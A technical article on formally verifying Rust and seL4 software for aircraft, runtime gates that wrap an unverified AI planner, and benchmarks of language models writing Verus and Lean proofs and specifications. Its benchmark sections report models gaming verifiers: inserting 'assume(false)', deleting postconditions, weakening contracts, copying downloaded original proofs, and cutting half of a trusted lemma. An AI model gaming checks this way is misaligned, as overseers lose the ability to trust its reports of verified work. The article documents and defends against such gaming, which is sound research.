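If both failures occur at once, the contract requires the gain to be both 1 and 0, which is impossible. AGREE found the error by separately checking whether any implementation could meet the contract. Without that check, a contradictory contract can make a system look safer than it is, because any property can be proved from a contradiction.

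### From the model to a Rust contract

INSPECTA's contract language for individual components is GUMBO. Hatcliff, Robby and colleagues (2025), in *Model-based Development for seL4 Microkit/Rust with Integrated Formal Methods using HAMR*, demonstrate it on an infant incubator from a handbook of the US Federal Aviation Administration. One component switches the heater on or off once a second. A simplified version of one of its rules looks like this:

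```
case REQ_MHS_2 "below the desired range: heater on":
    assume    regulator_mode == Normal
              && current_temp < lower_desired_temp;
    guarantee heat_control == On;
```

Another rule requires the heater to keep its previous state while the temperature is within the desired range. The contract therefore needs a variable that stores the last command.

HAMR, a code generator from Kansas State, turns the model into a Rust skeleton with a Verus contract, and an engineer fills in the body. HAMR also turns each rule into a Rust function that returns true or false, so the engineer can run thousands of random tests before attempting a proof.

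Each component reads its inputs, computes and then sends its outputs. Its inputs can't change while it computes, so Verus can treat the whole component as a function from inputs and stored values to outputs. Rust's ownership rules let a verifier treat the `apply` function the same way, but here the operating system and the generated code have to keep the inputs from changing.

Verus checks only the safe Rust code. Beneath this code, unsafe bindings connect the component to generated C code that moves values between components. If the C code delivered an hour-old temperature, the heater's proof would still hold for that value.

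Hatcliff and colleagues have written more than 150 pages of theory in the prover Isabelle to define how a model should run. They connected this definition to HAMR by manual inspection, and planned to prove the contract framework sound and extend the theory down towards seL4's proofs. HAMR shares a weakness with Hardin's Plexi and hax, since none of the three translators has been proved correct.

### Two firewalls and a driver

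The best evidence about the Rust link comes from DornerWorks. Its open aircraft runs an ordinary autopilot in a virtual machine, with one firewall for incoming network traffic and another for outgoing traffic. VanVossen (2025), in *Rust-based Drivers & Verified Rust Applications on seL4*, describes verifying both firewalls with no previous experience of formal methods. The work took 94 hours, including six with an expert, and Kansas State supplied a first draft of the contracts.

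Unit tests already covered about 95 percent of the code, and verification found only one new bug, a possible integer overflow. The requirements set no upper limit on an IPv4 packet's stated size, so VanVossen had to change the requirements and the specification as well as the code. An ACL2 proof about a RAR version of the code could have missed this bug, because the translation to ACL2 puts no upper limit on a `usize`.

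Some of the code became more complicated because Verus had no specifications for certain standard library functions. VanVossen also warns that a program can violate its contract even if it passes every random test and the tests cover all of its code.

The Ethernet driver beside the firewalls is also in Rust, but it has ten handwritten unsafe blocks and no proof yet. Some of these blocks handle memory that the network card reads and writes directly. If a driver gives the card a wrong address, the card could overwrite another program's memory without going through the kernel. A circuit called an IOMMU can restrict the card's memory access, and according to the abstracts of the seL4 Summit (2026), UNSW is still working on a clean model of it. The abstracts also describe a separate project in which the company Galois verified an existing Ethernet driver in C, along with a model of its device.

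### How far the kernel proofs reach

seL4's proofs depend on the processor. In 2022, Cofer and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had updated them for the 64-bit Arm boards in their helicopter demonstration, and the computer in the RapidEdge test has the same kind of processor. Proofcraft, a company that maintains the proofs, has since extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm. These show that one program can't change another's data, read it or block its access to resources without permission.

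RapidEdge also needs more than one processor core. The team divided it between two virtual machines and ran only one of them on seL4, because support for a separate kernel on each core was unfinished.

A kernel that isolates programs perfectly can still be configured to connect the wrong programs. Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues address this problem for Microkit, the framework for which HAMR generates configurations, in *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (2024). They verified Microkit's library and the step that turns a system description into access rights.

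Guarantees about timing are less settled than guarantees about memory. Heiser (2026), in *OS Perspective of MCS Safety*, describes a control loop that runs every 20 milliseconds and must meet its deadline, alongside a less critical network driver that must interrupt the loop or lose packets. An engineer should be able to show that the loop finishes on time without trusting the driver. That requires an upper bound on how long the kernel can take, and Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues are redoing an older analysis to provide one (*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, 2026).

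The kernel's proofs are also not yet connected to proofs about the programs that use it. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, calls this the "kernel–userland gap". Proofs about a program can't yet rely formally on what seL4's system calls do. Zhao (2026), in *RGSep for Verifying Microkit-Based Systems*, has proved that when three Microkit programs are connected in a row, every value in the last one's buffer is zero or more. More realistic examples are future work. Until someone closes this gap, an engineer has to argue informally that the firewall proofs and the kernel proofs fit together.

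With the move to Rust, the team gains a language that more engineers know, but the compiler at the bottom of the chain no longer has a proof. An earlier Collins project used CakeML, the ML dialect with a proved compiler. Hardin's 2024 slides show a plan to replace CakeML with the Rust compiler for software that checks whether other computers are trustworthy.

### Language models that repair contracts

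When AGREE finds that two contracts don't fit together, it produces a counterexample, a sequence of values that leads to the violation. Engineers find counterexamples hard to interpret. *Towards Trustworthy Integration of Generative AI in the MBSE Development Lifecycle* (Tahat, Amundson and colleagues, 2025) describes AGREE-Dog, an assistant that gives the counterexample, the model and the English requirements to a language model. The language model explains the problem and proposes a repair. The engineer can accept the repair with one click, and AGREE then checks the model again.

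The team tested the assistant on 13 scenarios with faults in an autonomous car's steering, transmission and top-level control. The team reports that all the contracts were valid at the end, that human input made up less than 0.1 percent of the workflow, and that repairs now take minutes instead of days or weeks.

Hardin argues that "any LLM hallucinations are rejected" because a mathematically rigorous model checker does the analysis. This is correct for a repair that leaves the contracts inconsistent, but a repair can also change what AGREE checks.

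Suppose a new version of the first component in Hardin's example can output anything below 25. AGREE reports that an output of 22 would violate the second component's assumption. A language model could propose any of these repairs, and AGREE would accept them all:

| Proposed repair | When it would be wrong | What would detect that |
|---|---|---|
| Put the first guarantee back to "below 18" but leave the code alone | The code still outputs 22 | Verus, on the first component |
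| Let the second component assume only "below 25" | Its code exceeds 38 for some of the new inputs | Verus, on the second component |
| Also raise the second component's guarantee, and the system's, from 38 to 48 | 38 was the highest safe value | Someone who knows where 38 came from |
| Assume that the system's input is below 5, which keeps the first output below 18 | Real inputs reach 9 | Tests or measurements of the real inputs |

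Verus covers the first two cases if someone runs it on those components. In the last two, every proof in the chain could succeed, but the system would meet a weaker contract than the one the engineers started with.

Tahat and colleagues acknowledge that some repairs violate system requirements, so they have the assistant follow predefined requirements. AGREE can enforce those requirements only if someone has written them as contracts that the language model can't edit. An engineer could lock the system's own assumptions and guarantees and let the assistant change only the contracts below them. Without that lock, a person might approve the change from 38 to 48 without noticing it, because the workflow involves so little human input.

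False assumptions also cause problems after deployment. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repairs robot controllers when the robot's surroundings violate an assumption behind the controller. A language model proposes new versions of the controller and formal methods verify them, which is faster than searching for a repair with formal methods alone.

The INSPECTA team has since used language models for more of the work. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) used one to write more than 40 GUMBO contracts for the incubator from 37 pages of English requirements. An ordinary coding agent had failed after 33 minutes and about 19 million input tokens. With reusable rules for turning requirements into contracts, the agent finished in 25 minutes and used about 5 million. The incubator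 was also the team's "golden example", so the rules may fit it better than they would fit an unfamiliar system. The application code was in a subset of Scala, and support for Rust and Verus on seL4 was the next step. By September 2026, Hatcliff was describing agents that develop models, contracts and Rust or C code, while people review the design and the properties at set points.

### An AI behind a gate

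So far the AI has been an engineer's assistant. It could also fly the aircraft, but no existing tool could prove that a large neural network always chooses a good route. Engineers could instead leave the AI unproved and verify a small program between it and the controls.

Collins built this design before INSPECTA, in a DARPA project called CASE. Cofer and colleagues describe a surveillance aircraft whose planning software was old code that nobody had verified. They put the planner in a virtual machine on seL4 and surrounded it with small components of three kinds:

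- A filter blocks messages in the wrong format. One of them passes only well-formed flight plans from the planner to the rest of the system.
- A monitor raises an alert. One watches for plans that enter forbidden zones or leave permitted ones, and another notices when the planner stops responding.
- A switch, or gate, blocks messages after an alert.

Engineers wrote contracts for the filters and monitors, and the SPLAT tool generated CakeML code from these contracts. SPLAT also proved that the code preserved the contracts' meaning down to the machine code, a stronger result than INSPECTA has for its Rust components. But CakeML programs occasionally pause to reclaim memory, and Cofer and colleagues say engineers should consider these pauses when timing must be strictly predictable.

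A correct filter does not protect against messages that go around it, so the safety argument for each filter also requires that the filter is still connected in the right place and that the model contains no other route. seL4 must then block any route that is not in the model.

This design suits an AI because the filter assumes nothing about its input. Let u be the AI's command, s the reported state of the aircraft and Safe(s) the set of commands that the engineers permit in that state. A gate with a fallback computes:

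$$\mathrm{gate}(u,s)=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } u\in\mathrm{Safe}(s)\\ \mathrm{fallback}(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To prove that the output is always in Safe(s), an engineer only has to show that the fallback is always in Safe(s). The proof holds for every u, regardless of why the AI chose it. The same is true of the proof for the speed limiter, which is a gate whose fallback is the nearest permitted speed.

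RapidEdge is a natural place to try this, because its output consists of commands for airspeed, bank angle and vertical speed. In 2025, Cofer listed a firewall, a security guard and a behaviour monitor for it as future features. A year later, Hatcliff's abstract for the seL4 Summit reported that HAMR could generate monitors from the contracts of components and of whole systems. It can also check rules with time limits, such as:

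$$\Box_{[0,M]}\left(\text{request}\rightarrow\Diamond_{[0,2]}\ \text{plan}\right)$$

This means a request at any step up to M leads to a plan within two steps. The monitor can't report a missing plan until those two steps have passed, so the aircraft needs something safe to do in the meantime.

Generated monitors can have bugs. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) concerns Copilot, a language for writing monitors, which a tool then translates into C. It cites reports that streams of arrays were translated into C code with undefined behaviour, and that a sign function gave different results for 0 in the C code and in Copilot's own interpreter. A monitor that computes the wrong sign for a speed of zero could raise an alert for a parked vehicle, or fail to raise one. The paper's remedy is to check each generated program against its specification,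 much as Vericert checks each schedule.

Cofer describes RapidEdge's planning and coordination but mentions no learned components. The gate's proof would be the same for a learned planner. However, if that planner often proposed forbidden commands, the gate would keep using the fallback, and the aircraft would be safe but never finish its mission.

### Where the gate's proof stops

The gate's theorem depends on s and on Safe(s) but establishes neither. If the navigation system places the aircraft 300 metres from its true position, even a perfect geofence monitor will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. In CASE's helicopter demonstration, engineers added monitors that checked reports from nearby aircraft for inconsistent positions and speeds. These checks catch crude forgeries, but they would miss a false track that moves smoothly, because its positions and speeds would be consistent.

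The permitted set can be wrong even when the sensors are right. Suppose a monitor raises an alert when the aircraft crosses a boundary, and the fallback is to turn away. By then it is too late. In a level turn at speed v and bank angle φ, the turning radius is:

$$r=\frac{v^2}{g\tan\varphi}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 71 metres. An aircraft that flies straight at the boundary travels that much further forward before it is parallel to the line. If the monitor runs once a second, the aircraft may cover another 20 metres before the monitor reacts. The alert therefore has to come at least 91 metres before the boundary, even without wind or the time it takes to bank.

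Now suppose another engineer has the gate limit the bank to 15 degrees to make the aircraft gentler. The turning radius grows to 152 metres, so a margin of 91 metres is no longer enough, even though the new limit seems safer. The monitor and the gate would both still meet their contracts, and AGREE could find the conflict only if the model included the aircraft's motion. This is a small example of a problem that Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta describes in a keynote abstract for the 2026 summit: "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

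No gate of this kind can check whether the AI has chosen the right goal. A plan to survey the wrong valley can be well formed, on time and inside every permitted zone. This limit is especially important because the aircraft that RapidEdge serves can deliver "kinetic or non-kinetic effects", which includes the use of weapons (Cofer, 2024, *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*). A gate could check that a target's coordinates lie in a permitted area, but not that the AI had correctly identified what was there.

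## AI-written proofs against human-written specifications

VanVossen spent 94 hours verifying the two firewalls on DornerWorks' aircraft. Labour on this scale is a major reason so little Rust code has proofs. According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), one project collected almost all the open-source systems verified with Verus and found only eight, totalling under 200,000 lines. Using a narrow subset of Rust reduces the labour, because provers handle simple code better. Another way to reduce it is for a person to write the specification and a language model to write the proof.

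### How VeruSAGE-Bench makes 849 tasks from eight systems

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, tested how well this works on those eight systems. They include an operating-system kernel, a memory allocator, a storage system and a controller for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. For each function that needed a proof, the team did the following:

1. They ran Verus in a mode that logs every definition it uses to check the function, and put those definitions in a single file.
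2. They deleted all the proofs in the file.
3. They marked every other function so that Verus assumes its contract.

The model has to write the proof for the one remaining function. An average file has 954 lines, 498 of them specification. The original developers needed 54 lines of proof.

In 460 of the 849 tasks, the developers' proof also used helper lemmas, which are facts they stated and proved separately. The normal tasks keep the statements of these lemmas, so the model can use the lemmas without proving them.

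In the simpler of two set-ups, an ordinary coding agent gets the file, a short prompt, Verus and a copy of Verus's standard library. It works in a container that holds no proofs from the same project, can run Verus any number of times, and decides when to stop. Sonnet 4.5 needed more than one run for all but 3 percent of its successful proofs.

The easiest way to make Verus accept a function is to change the question. A model could delete a difficult postcondition, or add this line at the top of the function:

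```rust
assume(false);
```

It makes Verus treat a contradiction as true, so Verus would accept even the speed limiter with the reversed comparison. A separate checker therefore compares each answer with the original file and rejects changes to the executable code or the contracts, new axioms, and assumptions like this one. The agent can run the checker too. Sonnet 4 cheated on 14 percent of tasks without the checker, Sonnet 4.5 on 7 percent and GPT-5 on 2 percent. All of them cheated on less than 1.5 percent when it was available.

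Most of the projects were public, so a model might have seen the proofs in training. To test for this, Yang and colleagues obtained the Atmosphere kernel's code from its developers in November 2025, before its release. Sonnet 4.5 proved 83 percent of the Atmosphere tasks and 81 percent of all tasks, while Opus 4.5 proved 93 and 94 percent. Sonnet's proofs also differed from the human ones, with a median overlap of 6.5 percent between the lines that each added. Memorisation therefore explains little of the models' success.

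### From 17 to 94 percent

These are the results for the normal tasks with the ordinary coding agent:

| Model | Released | Tasks proved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 17% | $0.80 | 3 min |
| Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 64% | $6.70 | 9 min |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 50% | $1.30 | 4 min |
| Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | 81% | $5.60 | 7 min |
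| Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 94% | $13.70 | 15 min |

The second set-up uses an agent built for Verus, with detailed instructions and more than 16 specialised helpers. It raised o4-mini's score from 17 to 41 percent but lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 81 to 67 percent. The agent makes the model fix one error at a time and stops after 20 minutes, while Sonnet on its own sometimes rewrote a whole proof in a few tries.

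The AI proofs are wordy. Where Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, it added a median of 24 lines, while the human experts added 9. In one proof, 16 lines were unnecessary because Verus could derive the result from a library lemma cited just above them. The extra lines don't weaken the theorem, but someone may have to maintain them.

Deciding which lemmas to prove is a large part of a human prover's work, but the normal tasks show which ones to prove. Yang and colleagues therefore made a second version of the 460 tasks with the lemmas removed. Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71 to 57 percent. Opus 4.5's fell only from 92 to 87 percent, but its average cost nearly quadrupled to $52.

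The Kubernetes controller was the hardest project. Without lemmas, Opus 4.5 proved 41 percent of the project's tasks at an average of $96 per attempt, or about $230 per finished proof. It spent more than $500 on one task and failed.

Many of the Kubernetes controller's proofs need an inductive invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The statement an engineer wants to prove often isn't inductive. Suppose a motor controller copies `target` to `speed` on each tick, then stores a new `target`, which the limiter keeps at or below 100. The engineer wants to prove that `speed` never exceeds 100. A state with a speed of 50 and a target of 300 satisfies that statement, but the next tick sets `speed` to 300, so the induction fails. It succeeds if the engineer proves the stronger statement that `speed` and `target` both stay at or below 100. For the Kubernetes controller,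 the stronger statement can involve the state of a whole cluster. Sonnet 4.5 couldn't find such statements, and Yang and colleagues give the same reason for Opus 4.5's failures on the project's normal tasks.

They doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars per function, and again after every edit. For most software they are probably right. For a flight controller, $230 is cheap compared with the months that Russinoff's proofs took, and the price is falling. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* trained a much smaller model on 6.9 million synthetic programs with proofs. On system code, the model proved 49 percent of the tasks, compared with 54 percent for Sonnet 4.5 in the same set-up, at about 2 percent of Sonnet's cost. In mathematics, Vals AI's *ProofBench* listed four models with perfect scores in October 2026, one of them at 56 cents per proof.

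### Proofs that the experts had not finished

Atmosphere also had proofs that its developers had not yet completed, and Sonnet 4.5 completed 33 of them. Ten were lemmas in a single file, which together took 12 minutes and cost $11. The other 23 came from a group of 25 functions and averaged 13.5 minutes and $8.45 each. The developers had left partial proofs for 17 of the functions. Sonnet completed 16 of these when it could see the partial proof, but only 6 from scratch.

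Sonnet also found that five of the lemmas in the file needed correcting, and the experts agreed. According to one lemma, removing the first element of a sequence leaves no other element with the same value, which is false for the sequence 1, 1. After Verus rejected several proofs, Sonnet found this counterexample and added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates. The main benchmark's checker would have rejected this change, and rightly, because a person should approve any change to a theorem's statement.

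AI-written proofs have since entered a working project. In *KVerus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to verify 23 functions in the memory-management code of Asterinas, another Rust kernel. Its developers accepted the proofs, which make up 21 percent of the proof code in that module. Engineers still had to repair some incorrect specifications and tidy some of the proofs. They also had to adapt the verification code to changes in Verus eight times in six months, so finished proofs still need maintenance.

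### Newer models and concurrent code

Microsoft maintains a public ranking for VeruSAGE-Bench, described on its page *About the Leaderboard*. In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) still cite Opus 4.5's 93.9 percent from that ranking in October 2026. That score leaves little room for newer models to show an improvement, so they built a harder test.

They start from a function or theorem at the top of a verified project and remove its supporting proofs step by step. At level 1, the agent has to prove a single missing lemma. At the last level, it has to prove the target with all the supporting lemmas removed. One small example is a function that checks whether a list is sorted and contains no value more than twice. Its original proof uses 17 lemmas, which gives 24 levels.

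The team ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna on 60 such series, with a limit of $5 per attempt. Sol solved the last level in 52 of them and Luna in 49, but each could reliably solve only 35 percent of all levels, because a few series contain most of the levels. All eight series that Sol failed to finish have at least 86 levels. The longest has 894 and ends in a proof that four Kubernetes controllers on one cluster are safe and eventually settle into a stable state. On that series, Sol reliably reached level 23 and Luna level 27.

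The budget explains some of this, since 88 of Sol's 107 failed attempts ran out of money. Luna never reached the limit but often gave up early, sometimes after wrongly concluding that the task was impossible. It still did almost as well as Sol for about a fifth of the cost. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which Silva and colleagues tried on the longest series from each project, solved no level that either GPT-6 model failed.

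In a first run with internet access, Sol downloaded the original projects in 11 attempts and copied their proofs. Silva and colleagues discarded that run and blocked network access. Their checker also flagged shortcuts in 13 percent of Sol's attempts and 24 percent of Luna's. Luna once deleted half of a trusted lemma and proved only the other half. After the checker flagged this, Luna restored the deleted half and proved both.

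A vehicle's software also has threads that run at the same time. One might change the speed limit while another reads it, and a proof has to cover every order in which these steps can happen. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on such proofs. In Verus, these proofs often use ghost code, which exists only for the verifier and can record, for example, which thread has permission to use a piece of memory. The benchmark has 75 tasks that mostly involve a gap in one function, and 17 in which the agent must fill all the selected gaps in a module.

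Four coding agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, with 20 minutes per task, each solved between 56 and 64 of the 75 smaller tasks, but only 5 to 8 of the 17 modules. All four failed on seven of the smaller tasks and seven of the modules. Sonnet 4.6 then solved five of those tasks and one of those modules. Neither this study nor *SeVerus* tested Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which did far better than GPT-6 Sol on proofs in Lean.

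### From Rust to Lean

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification translates Rust into Lean with Aeneas or hax. A person states a theorem about the translated code, and people and AI provers look for a proof. Lean's kernel, its core proof checker, then accepts or rejects each finished proof.

They applied this to cryptographic code that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. Their most complete result concerns a function that shortens a polynomial f. It takes the values f(x) and f(−x) and a random number β, and computes

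$$\mathrm{fold}=\frac{f(x)+f(-x)+\beta\,\dfrac{f(x)-f(-x)}{x}}{2}$$

modulo a prime p. An example in ordinary numbers shows the effect. If f(x) = 3 + 5x, x = 2 and β = 4, the two values are 13 and −7, and the result is (6 + 4 × 10) / 2 = 23. This equals 3 + 4 × 5, so the function has merged the two coefficients into one. The theorem says that the Rust version returns exactly what a mathematical library defines as the fold, and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows. It requires every input to be less than p, and p² to fit in 64 bits.

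People did the difficult part of that proof. The AI prover Aleph, from the company Logical Intelligence, proved two theorems about a different function, which decides how much to fold in each round. The first is that the result never exceeds a given maximum, and the second is that it never exceeds the distance to the final size. Both assume that the function returned a result, so they don't rule out a panic. As printed, the second also covers only calls in which one optional input is missing. Four more theorems about this function still had Lean's `sorry` in place of a proof, although a table in the paper lists all six under "What was proved."

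Klaus and colleagues found that AI provers handled case distinctions and simple arithmetic well, but that people still had to find the loop invariants. Newer models can do more of the work. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) gave eight agents 159 Rust programs translated into Lean, with human-written specifications. Opus 5.5 proved 73 percent of them, GPT-6 Sol 19 percent and Opus 4.5 only 4 percent, although Opus 4.5 proved 94 percent of the VeruSAGE tasks. Li and Wang allowed it only 100 tool calls per program, and the tasks differ in other ways, but the gap shows that a model's success rate with one verifier is a poor guide to its success rate with another.

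Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues at Amazon (2026) report a similar contrast in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. Their system, which uses Claude Fable 5, proved 669 of 672 problems from a well-known mathematics benchmark. It proved 52.7 percent of 2,000 statements about translated Rust programs within half an hour each. Some of the unproved statements may be false, because the team's method also generates false statements on purpose. But real programs also take extra work, because a proof must show that every sum fits in its type and every index is in range, even when neither affects the mathematical answer.

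Li and Wang avoided much of that work. Their tool replaces floating-point numbers with exact ones and can replace machine integers with unlimited ones. Li and Wang acknowledge that their proofs are about idealised computations.

### Which Rust features broke the translation

Aeneas couldn't translate generic functions that depend on the properties of a type, or code that runs loops in parallel, and it couldn't include code from outside libraries. Klaus and colleagues worked around these limits by writing a separate, simpler version of the function and verifying that version. The fold theorem, for example, applies to a version that works only on 64-bit integers. They call this version equivalent to the production code but report no proof of that.

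Binder is the part of Android that apps use to exchange messages with the system, and its driver now has a Rust version in the Linux kernel. For *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, Klaus (2026) asked the driver's maintainer what would be worth proving. The maintainer first answered that no input from an app should make the driver panic, since a panic in the kernel could crash the phone.

The code that reads these messages uses a union, a type that lets a program interpret the same bytes in several ways. A tag in the message indicates which interpretation applies. Aeneas doesn't support unions and produced no Lean code for this part. Klaus and the developers of Aeneas replaced the union with an array of 40 bytes, plus functions that read each field from a fixed position. The compiler checks assertions that the positions and sizes match the real kernel structures. Conditions that programmers had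 written in comments beside the unsafe code became explicit statements in Lean.

Klaus then proved that for every input, the code returns either a valid object or an error, and never panics. The proof covers only the code that reads messages, and it relies on one axiom about the function that gives the size of a type. The maintainer's second property, that the driver later cleans up exactly the objects it translated, is still unproved.

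The assertions make the new version more credible, but they check only the layout. If one of the new functions read the right two bytes in the wrong order, as libcrux did, every assertion would still hold. Code that rejected every message would also satisfy the theorem about panics.

Klaus also ran all 92,000 lines of Rust in the kernel through Charon, the first stage of Aeneas. Of the 28 failures, 27 came from a missing model of the kernel's own library, and none came from a language feature. But the four parts of the kernel that Klaus considers most important to verify all use the kind of union that the next stage rejects, so the pipeline cannot verify them.

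### Why a proof doesn't need a trustworthy author

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a guess or a hostile stranger. A formal proof can likewise be checked without trusting its source. Lean's kernel checks each step, so an AI-written proof fails if it contains a made-up lemma or a false claim.

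This approach works only if the AI can't change what is being checked. The tool that judged Li and Wang's agents rejects any proof that changes the theorem or uses extra axioms. Verus needs similar protection. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) warns that assumptions and axioms about unverified functions can hide a weakened specification while Verus still reports success.

The checker must also be correct. Lean's kernel does little except check proof steps, so experts can examine it closely. Verus requires users to trust a much larger system. An AI that submits hundreds of attempts and keeps whatever passes is more likely than a person to hit a bug in such a system by accident.

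Even a perfect checker does not fix errors in the specification, the arithmetic model or the synthesis tool. The first contract for the speed limiter allowed full reverse when a request was out of range, and a better prover would only prove that contract sooner. A proof about unlimited integers does not cover a sum that wraps around, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Vivado would still have dropped a bit from the circuit it produced.

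Making proofs easier to produce does help where a project stopped proving because the work was too hard or too slow. For example, an AI prover might have exposed the wrong decompression constant in libcrux by attempting the proofs that the build skipped.

AI could also help to verify the tools themselves, since most of the work on Vericert went into its proofs. As well as proof labour, verifying a Rust translator such as Plexi or hax requires a formal definition of Rust to compare the translation with, and Rust's rules for unsafe code are still unsettled.

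### Is a narrow subset still worth it?

Restricting Rust to a subset makes proofs easier to find and keeps the translation simple enough to trust. AI has greatly weakened the first reason for using a subset. Verus accepts far more of Rust than Hardin's subset includes, and Opus 4.5 could still prove most of the tasks from real systems.

The second reason still holds. If the rule that gives a construct its mathematical meaning is wrong, every proof that uses it may be wrong about the real program, and a better prover won't detect the error. The translation of `%` from Rust to F* had such an error. With fewer constructs, people have fewer rules to get right and can compare the translated program with the original by eye, as Russinoff intended for RAC. But a small language doesn't guarantee good rules. Hardin's translation puts no upper limit on a `usize`, while Verus checks for overflow in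 a much larger language.

The main argument against a narrow subset is that code must be rewritten to fit it. Rewriting can introduce or hide mistakes, as Symbolic Software suspected had happened with the loop in libcrux that someone changed to suit a tool. It can also remove protection, as copying removed the protection against using outdated versions of Hardin's list. Some software also needs the missing features. For example, nobody can write a kernel in RAR, because a kernel needs threads and unsafe code.

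An AI can rewrite the code in minutes, but someone still has to show that the new version behaves like the old one. Proving this requires a mathematical definition of what the original code does, one that covers the feature the translator couldn't handle. This is why Klaus had to rely on assertions about layout for Binder.

This problem does not arise if the vehicle runs the restricted version itself, as RAR allows. That seems worth doing for a speed limiter, or for a gate between an AI and the controls, because such code is short, needs no unions or generic types, and may be something engineers want to turn into a circuit. Verus is the better choice for a network driver or a kernel when proofs take little effort to produce, because it supports a wider language.

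## When AI also writes the specification

So far a person has written the contracts, and the AI has only had to prove that code meets them. If one AI system writes the code, the contract and the proof, all three can agree with each other and still be wrong. Verus would accept this speed limiter:

```rust
fn limit_speed(t: i32, limit: i32) -> (r: i32)
    requires
        0 <= limit,
    ensures
        -limit <= r <= limit,
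{
    0
}
```

The proof is valid even though this function never turns the motor. The fuller contract given earlier also requires r = t for requests in range, which rules the function out.

A precondition can also be too strong. If an AI keeps the fuller contract but adds the precondition that t is already between −L and L, a function that returns t unchanged will verify, even though it limits nothing. Verified callers would have to prove that their requests are in range, but an unverified planner could request 250 and the motor would get 250.

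An AI agent usually keeps working until the verifier reports success, and weakening a contract is often easier than finding a proof. So an agent can weaken a contract without intending to deceive.

### How often AI-written contracts are wrong

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five language models write Verus contracts and proofs for 762 small Rust tasks. Verus accepted about half of the 13,716 attempts. The team then checked 7,081 of the accepted contracts by looking for ones that exclude every input or allow every output, testing each contract on concrete inputs and outputs, and using Verus to compare it with the benchmark's own contract.

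| Result | Accepted contracts |
|---|---|
| Excludes every input or allows every output | 104 (1.5%) |
| Fails at least one concrete case | 1,672 (23.6%) |
| Passes all three checks | 2,995 (42.3%) |

One of the faulty contracts was for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given a collection of [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9] and still satisfy the contract. If a vehicle used a function with such a contract to choose the shortest of several planned routes, it could end up with a route that nobody had planned.

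The share of wrong contracts is probably well below the 53.5 percent that failed at least one check. More than half of those failed only the comparison, which may just mean that Verus couldn't find a proof. Sometimes the benchmark's own contract was flawed. For example, its contract for finding the smallest number in an array didn't require the result to be in the array, but all 11 accepted AI contracts did.

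A model's success with the verifier was a poor guide to the quality of its contracts. Verus accepted DeepSeek-Reasoner's work 24 percentage points more often than Llama's, but the two models' contracts were about equally correct.

Most of these models are now old. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 581 programming-contest problems, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The agents wrote only the specification. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 percent right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8 percent and Opus 4.6 51.1 percent.

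Some of the failures are harmless, because a specification that doesn't compile can't mislead anyone. Specifications that accept too much are more worrying. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every valid input and correct output on 76.6 percent of the problems, but on about 19 percent of all the problems they did so while also accepting an invalid input or a wrong output.

Writing the program was often easier than specifying it. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, the model solved 153 correctly in Python.

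### A textbook in verified Rust

Brian Milnes, an early engineer at Amazon and Zillow, used language models to implement and verify the algorithms in the textbook *Algorithms Parallel and Sequential*. *APAS-VERUS* (Milnes, 2026) reports 121 algorithm variants, 81 of them parallel. Milnes did not know Rust when he began, and he learned Verus during the project.

| | Rust version | Verified version |
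|---|---|---|
| Period | August to October 2025 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
| Milnes's time | 309 hours | 1,123 hours |
| Source code | 45,485 lines | 186,223 lines |

Milnes spent less than $7,000 on AI. He values his own time at $375,000 a year, which brings the total cost to about $312,000, roughly 98 percent of it for human work.

Eight AI agents worked on the verified version. Before each task they read about 6,200 lines of coding standards, which Milnes wishes he had written earlier. When an agent told him Verus couldn't do something, he had the agent run an experiment. Of 168 experiments, 107 succeeded and 61 ran into real limits.

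He also built tools to check the agents' work. One lists every place where the code assumes something without proof, and the count fell from 238 to zero. But the project still has axioms about equality and a class of functions that Milnes had to accept without proof. Another tool removes the many unnecessary proof steps the agents wrote. Deleting one assertion saved 104 seconds of computing per run.

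A more serious problem was running time. Milnes had Claude Opus compare each function's running time with the textbook's figure, which exposed 16 faults in parallel algorithms. A contract that covers only the result can't catch such faults, because a "parallel" sort that did all its work on one processor would still return a sorted list.

Milnes likes Rust's speed, its ownership rules and its clear distinction between data that can change and data that can't. He finds its modules weak and circular data structures awkward. His sharpest complaint is that Rust counts standard containers such as `Vec` as safe even though they can lose their data. Memory safety doesn't require a container to keep what a program puts in it, so anyone who needs that guarantee has to prove it.

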